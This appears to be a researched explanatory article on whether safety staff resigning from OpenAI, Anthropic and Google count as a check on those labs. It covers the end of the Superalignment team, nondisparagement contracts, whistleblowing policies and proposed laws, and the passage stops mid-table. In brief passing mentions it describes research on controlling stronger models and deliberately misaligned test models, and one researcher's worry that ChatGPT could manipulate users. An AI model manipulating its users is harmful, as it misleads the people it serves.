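# Do public resignations of AI lab safety staff act as an effective check on labs?

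## Who has left AI labs over safety, and what did they say?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work to study, measure or reduce the risks of those models. Since 2023, a series of safety staff and a few colleagues from other parts of the labs have resigned publicly, meaning that they left voluntarily and told the public why. Most said in some form that their employer was building powerful systems faster than it was learning to control them. Outsiders see little of what happens inside frontier labs, so public resignations are one of the few ways they hear from people who worked there.

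These resignations are an effective check if they make a lab act differently than it otherwise would have. Whether they do depends partly on the kind of resignation. A resignation can be a warning, in which someone with inside knowledge gives up a salary and perhaps some shares to tell outsiders that something is wrong. It can be leverage, since labs compete for a small pool of researchers and suffer when they lose them. Or it can be an ordinary career move by someone who wanted a different job and also had a grievance. One departure can be all three.

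The usual terms for describing such departures come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to change it, which he called voice. Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, but they need voice to learn what it is. Hirschman thought that the two often worked against each other. When the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people who would have complained, and its officials may welcome the lack of complaints. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he suggested that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may even want awkward critics to have somewhere else to go. He later accepted that exit could also strengthen voice, as in East Germany in 1989, when the stream of people leaving led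 those who stayed to protest for change. A public resignation combines exit with a final use of voice, and it is unclear from the theory alone whether it puts more or less pressure on a lab.

Three tests make the question something that evidence can answer:

1. Did the lab change how it treats departing staff, for instance the contracts that stop them from criticising it?
2. Did the lab change its safety work or its decisions about releasing models?
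3. Did outsiders such as legislators, regulators and courts gain power over the lab?

A change at a lab after a resignation doesn't show that the resignation caused it, because the change might have happened anyway. Timing is weak evidence because the labs were usually under other pressures at the same time. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, within days of the best-known departures, OpenAI also faced a backlash over a synthetic voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. Better evidence would be an account from people involved of why the lab acted, or a comparison with labs that made the same change without losing anyone.

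### The end of the Superalignment team

The best-known departures came from OpenAI in May 2024. Their background goes back to 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and the company expected that to fail once the AI was far more capable than its supervisors. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and check that its techniques caught them.

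Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over that period.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%, and that leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have argued in 2024 that it still had time to deliver. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

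In November 2023 the team also lost Sutskever's protection. He sat on OpenAI's board, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him of the decision. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work or helped direct the team again, which left it without anyone senior enough to win arguments over chips. Five of the sources said the chip shortage got worse after the board crisis, and another said it had been a problem from the start.

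Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). Because he made no complaint, his departure was not strictly a public resignation. Outsiders inferred a safety motive from the board vote and from his founding in June of Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence.

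Leike resigned within a day of Sutskever and explained why in a thread on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported it the same day. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and named security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact among the areas it had neglected.

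OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep growing as the stakes rose. But the safety work they described in their statement differed from what the Superalignment team had been set up to do. It emphasized rigorous testing of models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones.

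The complaint about computing power is the best-supported part of Leike's thread. It could be checked against a published promise, and several people with knowledge of the team backed it up, anonymously because they feared for their jobs or shares. The line about shiny products is a judgement about priorities and is much harder to check. Some commentators drew a broad conclusion from the two together. An article in Lawfare argued that the best explanation for the team's dissolution was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, since a company can take a risk seriously and still give too few resources to the team working on it, or prefer another approach to the problem.

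After the resignations, OpenAI's first move was to disband the team whose treatment Leike had complained about. This closely resembles Hirschman's example of the public school. But the team had lost its most powerful advocate six months earlier and had never received the resources it was promised, so OpenAI might well have folded it into other groups before long anyway. The resignations probably made that happen sooner.

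### The exodus of 2024 and Miles Brundage

Other safety staff left OpenAI more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI systems, about 16 remained in August. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo said of the departures, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

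The number needs some care because it comes from one former employee, four months after he left, and he told Goldman that he could not speak to the reasoning behind every departure. Most of the people counted published no complaint. By his account, some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so the research did not shrink in proportion to the headcount. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record on safe systems and welcomed rigorous debate. Even so, a group that loses nearly half its members within months has a problem, and pay or ordinary turnover does not obviously explain it.

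Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. Two months later Miles Brundage, a more senior colleague, left with a milder version of the same complaint. He had spent six years at OpenAI and was its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, that the constraints on publishing had "become too much" for him. He added that some constraints were reasonable in industry, and that he had helped to write OpenAI's own. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he argued for regulation.

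The post was widely quoted for its claim that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the rest of the world is unprepared too. Brundage wrote that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, though it reads as an accusation out of context. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He also recommended working at OpenAI to most people who could, especially on safety and security.

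Brundage's exit was both a warning about the whole industry, addressed mostly to policymakers, and a career move. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, offered another possible motive. OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's role over the years while hiring senior policy people around him, and the transfer of his economics group to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. This is speculation, and Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment. His departure seems to have put little pressure on OpenAI, which wished him well, offered him funding and early access to models for his new work, and split the rest of his team among other groups.

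Within six months, OpenAI had broken up two safety teams as their leaders left. The second break-up led Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research, to resign at the end of November. She told colleagues that, with him and the team gone, she no longer saw a place for her kind of work at the company. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, left the same month and explained in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him.

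### Before and after 2024

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the oldest case on the list and the least critical of an employer. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But he said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. His exit gave weight to the general warning about AI but did not identify a problem that Google could have fixed.

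Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 differed in how specific their public statements were. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter on 9 February warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reasonably called the letter cryptic. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say which values or actions he meant. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a *New York Times* essay objecting to the company's advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. Readers can follow up Hitzig's complaint by watching what OpenAI does with advertisements, but Sharma's letter gives them nothing similar to track.

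The most recent case is David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. In October 2026 he argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI labs should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

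Some people who resigned over safety, including Hinton and Jacob Coxon, did not work on it. Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he quit in September 2026, he decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

The table lists the main cases, but it omits most people who left over safety concerns without saying so publicly.

| Who left, and which lab | Date | Stated reason | Next job |
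|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI risk | None; independent public speaking |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | Feared that new products came before safety | None reported at the time; later testified to the US Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost trust that its leaders would handle AGI responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
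| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | None given in public | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety behind products; too little computing power | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish; independence | Nonprofit AI policy work |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | November 2024 | No place left for her work after her team's end | A break, then Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare |
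| Steven Adler, OpenAI | November 2024 | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Independent research and writing |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "world in peril"; difficulty of acting on values | None; said he hoped to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising strategy and the risk of manipulation | None reported at the time |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Labs racing to superintelligence | None; leaving the industry |
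| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Launches too fast for proper care | None reported at the time |

Two well-known departures are left out because they were not ordinary resignations. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned in 2020 or Google fired her.

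## What did OpenAI and other labs change after the 2024 departures?

The clearest change was to OpenAI's exit documents, which until May 2024 included a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Many employers use such agreements, but they usually offer extra severance pay in return for a signature. OpenAI offered only to let people keep their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned.

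### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI's exit terms made departing employees' vested equity conditional on signing a general release. OpenAI staff often get most of their pay as equity, and they tend to think of it as theirs once it has vested. Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of the company's documents, found that departing employees had to sign the release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

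Signing was also risky for anyone who might later want to speak out. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, people who signed took on unlimited personal liability for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company, so a critical blog post could in principle have bankrupted its author.

The agreement was also secret. Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, broke the story on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She reported that the agreement bound people for life, and that even acknowledging its existence was a breach. People thinking of joining OpenAI therefore could not learn about the terms from those who had left. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed away the right to complain.

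Most departing employees gave in and signed. When one declined and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future "tender events". OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets employees sell shares to chosen buyers, and years could pass without one. Without access to these offers, he would still have owned his equity but had no practical way to turn it into money.

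### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at stake at about $2 million. He expected to lose it, and estimated in an online discussion that it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

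In May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his. But he could not have known this in April, when he had good reason to think that refusing would cost him most of what he owned.

### How OpenAI reversed the terms

Altman responded on X on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Altman also wrote, Kahn reported, that the company was already correcting its exit paperwork and that former employees with concerns could come to him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team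 had caught it about a month earlier.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, included documents that were hard to reconcile with this account. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition plainly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce the holding of anyone it terminated to zero, and similar discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

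This evidence makes the leadership's claim of ignorance harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that Altman had read the clauses, since chief executives sign a lot of paperwork. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction. Company representatives had also pressed people to sign within seven days that same spring, around the time OpenAI had supposedly noticed the problem.

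The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had already signed. The next day, it wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The release did not cover "mutual" clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee, according to a company statement quoted by Quartz. These clauses were probably most common among senior people who had negotiated their own exits and who may have had the most to tell. OpenAI also did not promise that critics could take part in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company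 did not expect this to change.

Later sales offer some reassurance. Keegan reports in *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares in October 2025, though the number does not show whether any prominent critics were among them. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who called the labs overvalued while he still held OpenAI equity that he could not sell. He said the equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Criticising the industry in that position would have been much riskier under the old terms.

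### Why OpenAI gave way

Resignations alone did almost nothing to change these terms. OpenAI had used them since 2019 and kept them through years of departures, even after the largest walkout over safety, in 2020, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. If anything, resignations made the problem worse, because each departing employee who signed could not warn the others.

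Kokotajlo's refusal mattered more, because somebody had to be free to talk about the agreement. It may also have prompted the internal review that Kwon described, which he dated to "about a month" before mid-May, roughly when Kokotajlo left. But OpenAI announced nothing between his refusal and the first Vox report. If it was fixing the problem, it had not told the people who were still bound by the agreement.

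Piper's reporting was the main cause of the changes, and the documents had more effect than the first story. After the first story, Altman made a promise about equity and offered to help anyone who asked him. After the documents came out, OpenAI released nearly everyone and promised to contact them itself. Both concessions came within about a day of publication and dealt with the specific terms Piper had just described. Leike's thread and the Scarlett Johansson affair, which broke in the same week, don't explain changes that specific, though they probably made OpenAI keener to end the story.

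Current employees supplied much of the pressure. Vox's sources inside OpenAI described a firestorm after the first report, because the clauses threatened the savings of everyone who still worked there. A lab that pays people largely in equity needs them to trust that the equity is real. Public resignations and refusals can therefore give staff leverage, but this case was unusually favourable, with features that a dispute over how many chips to give alignment researchers would lack. The complaint was about money, every employee shared it, documents proved it, and OpenAI could fix it by giving up a power that it said it had never used.

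OpenAI has since reduced the financial cost of quitting early, though for a reason unrelated to dissent. In 2025 it shortened and then abolished the minimum time that new staff had to work before their equity vested, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An executive told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

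### Safety work at OpenAI

The departures had much less visible effect on OpenAI's safety work. Altman and Brockman's public answer to Leike did not address his complaint about computing power.

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, left the committee in September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety.

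This is the most substantial change to safety oversight that followed the departures, and they probably contributed to it. The timing fits, and OpenAI had reason to show that someone was in charge of safety after losing the heads of its best-known safety team. But it had also just begun training its next frontier model and had been rebuilding its board since the crisis of November 2023, so it might have created something similar anyway. It is also hard to tell how the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

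OpenAI's unkept promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power is a better test, because it included a specific figure. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team its requests for extra chips had failed, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power prevented it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

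In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its 20% computing commitment. Kwon replied that it had always applied to safety work across the whole company over several years, rather than to one team. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2023 announcement, which set the computing power aside for aligning superintelligence. Under Kwon's wider reading, OpenAI could count ordinary product testing towards the 20%, and outsiders could not check the total without knowing what the company included.

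The *New Yorker* returned to the promise in an April 2026 investigation. According to a summary of it, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the team's actual share of computing power was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier. The resignations made the shortfall public and led senators to ask about it, but there is no sign that anyone got more chips as a result.

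OpenAI also kept closing teams. It first gave Leike's responsibilities to John Schulman, who left for Anthropic in August 2024. The AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage left that October. A third group, Mission Alignment, began in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, moved its half-dozen members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company described this as routine reorganisation.

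That may be a fair description of the last case, since Mission Alignment was small and did little technical research. But OpenAI closed three groups assigned to long-term questions in 21 months. Their members could often continue similar work elsewhere in the company, but they no longer had a team leader whose job was to argue for that work when it competed with products for chips and staff. If the 2024 resignations had worked as leverage on this point, one would expect OpenAI to have become more careful about closing such teams, and it did not.

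The departures also do little to explain why labs now publish written safety policies, which describe the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the safeguards they plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the practice to September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its own policy in December 2023, before Leike left. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Most of the twelve had lost no one in a public dispute over safety.

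### Nondisparagement terms and whistleblowing policies at other labs

The nondisparagement scandal spread beyond OpenAI. In July 2024, after a post on the forum LessWrong accused Anthropic of using similar agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that some of its severance agreements had included nondisparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October the company added a similar commitment to its safety policy.

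Anthropic began this clean-up nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Anthropic had had no comparable public resignation, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's experience prompted it to review its own contracts. This is the best evidence that the OpenAI departures changed behaviour at another lab. It also helped that Anthropic had less to give up, because its clauses came with severance and it had not threatened to take back equity people had already earned.

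Meta, by contrast, enforced a nondisparagement clause in at least one case. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had not worked on AI safety, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. The clause was in her severance agreement. The exit terms at Google DeepMind and xAI are not publicly known.

Whistleblowing policies are easier to compare. They set out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will protect those who do. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the other labs to do the same, attributes this to public pressure over the nondisparagement terms. The appeal comes from campaigners with an interest in showing that pressure works, but their explanation is plausible because OpenAI faced the scandal and none of its main rivals published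 a full policy.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has tracked whistleblowing policies at other labs. In July 2025, its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) listed only fragments of a public policy at Meta and at Google DeepMind, whose staff come under Alphabet's general code of conduct. The November edition reported that Anthropic still had no public policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic and xAI told the institute that they had internal policies, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

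The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored the quality of the policies out of 10 on each criterion. The table shows the overall averages beside what is known about exit terms.

| Lab | Nondisparagement terms for leavers | Whistleblowing policy, November 2025 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Standard until May 2024, then dropped except for mutual clauses | Public | 4.8 |
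| Anthropic | In some severance agreements; removed from June 2024 | Internal; publication planned | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Not publicly known | Not public in full | 4.9 |
| Meta | In at least one severance agreement, enforced in 2025 | Not public in full | 2.2 |
| xAI | Not publicly known | Internal | 1.0 |

The scores don't follow the history of resignations. Google scored highest, although Geoffrey Hinton, its best-known departure, praised the company when he left. OpenAI got full marks for making its policy easy to find but only 3 out of 10 for the range of people the policy protects, while Anthropic and Google each got 10. The pressure of 2024 seems to have made OpenAI more open about its policy without making the policy better than its rivals'. The scores call for some caution because the institute relied partly on labs' descriptions of documents that outsiders can't read.

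Anthropic may have published its whistleblowing policy since then. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that it was preparing to do so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's undated comparison, *AI Companies*, lists OpenAI as the only one of six labs with a public policy, but it may predate any publication by Anthropic. None of the six publishes what happens to the reports it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the reporting channels or whether a report has ever changed a decision.

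## Did the departures lead to laws and outside oversight?

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. But much of what safety staff complained about in 2024, such as rushing safety tests or denying chips to a safety team, was probably legal, even if it was reckless. An employee who reported such a concern to a government agency therefore had little protection if the lab fired them for it.

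*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but only for government employees. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a general law protecting private employees who report violations to the authorities or their superiors. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to attack their models to find weaknesses, and does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. In a separate commentary, the institute argued that a new California law for AI staff would probably be redundant unless it added something like protection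 for those warnings.

The law also limits secrecy agreements, but these limits have a similar gap, because they help little when a danger breaks no law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies from impeding people who want to tell it about possible securities violations. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. If a danger is serious but legal, an employee could argue that a court should refuse, on grounds of public policy, to enforce a contract that hides it. But they would have to break the contract before finding out whether a judge agreed.

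### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees made the gap their main complaint in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed, and Hinton endorsed the letter. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Leaving made it easier to speak openly, at least once OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement terms.

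The letter asked labs to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

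The fourth request was the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if their company had one, but wanted them to be free to go public until it did. Companies can object that an employee who is wrong about a risk can still do lasting damage by publishing a secret. The signatories replied that labs could avoid most such disclosures by building a channel that staff trusted.

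OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already granted most of the letter's first request in May, and its October 2024 whistleblowing policy partly met the second. It did not accept the fourth. The letter had more influence on legislators, who cited it when they began asking OpenAI questions.

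### The SEC complaint and the Senate

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that a letter of 1 July urged the agency to enforce its rules aggressively. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards Congress created for successful whistleblowers.

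The complaint was about the contracts because the SEC had the power to punish OpenAI for those, but not to order it to test a model for longer. More than two years later, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI. It still enforces the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a settled case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing. OpenAI changed its contracts promptly, but that doesn't fully explain the lack of action, because in 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though it had agreed to fix its wording. The SEC may have investigated OpenAI privately, but there is no public sign that it did.

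Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for OpenAI's revised agreements, records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He cited the Right to Warn letter and a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley's office said that the company had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested in July.

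On 17 September 2024, Saunders and Helen Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Toner, a former OpenAI director, had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and then lost her board seat. Saunders said that AGI might arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. The security claim was much more specific than most public resignation statements. An inspector could have checked it, but no agency had a duty to inspect OpenAI before the hearing, and the hearing did not create such a duty.

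Toner told the senators that outsiders underestimated how seriously the leading labs took the goal of building AGI, and how soon many of their staff expected it. She recommended transparency requirements, independent audits and whistleblower protection, and said the companies' good intentions would not be enough.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill has five other sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, 2025). They include Brian Schatz, who led the group of five senators that asked Altman about the 20% computing promise, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders.

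The bill would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to private AI companies. Staff could report a danger to public safety, public health or national security without having to show that anyone had broken a law. The bill would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal an AI system, which is very close to what Saunders described to the Senate. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or take claims to private arbitration. People who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and double their lost pay.

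Some of the bill's advocates still want it broadened. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill met most of the requirements for strong legislation but might not cover outside evaluators whom labs hire to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws.

The bill has made little progress by itself. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows it still in the committee that received it in May 2025. Its best chance came in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues note that this version also covers contractors. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions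 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The protections had not become law by early December. If they do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a June draft that includes a section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. That might weaken the protections that California already has. Members of Congress proposed further bills after Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

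OpenAI's former staff probably influenced the Grassley bill. Grassley's 2024 letter to Altman cites their open letter, and the background section of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions his letter. But Grassley had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for more than a decade, and he was also responding to anonymous whistleblowers and newspaper investigations. The departures probably explain why he turned to AI in 2024, but they explain less about why he cared about whistleblowers or why a bill with support from both parties has been stuck for a year and a half.

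### California's two bills

California went further. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed the bill, and in August 2024 its former employees Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the state's leaders to rebut the company, pointing out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now resisting it. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a separate letter supporting the bill.

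Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh) notes that the veto also blocked the bill's protections for employees. But Newsom said he objected to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which left room for the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to bring the whistleblower terms back. Wiener did so early in 2025 in SB 53, which at first contained little else apart from a plan for a public computing cluster. The bill later gained requirements for labs to publish their safety plans, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

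The whistleblower terms changed on the way:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Federal bill (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on risk | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version |
| What they may report | Violations of the act, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law, a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses |
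| To whom | State Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | State Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers |

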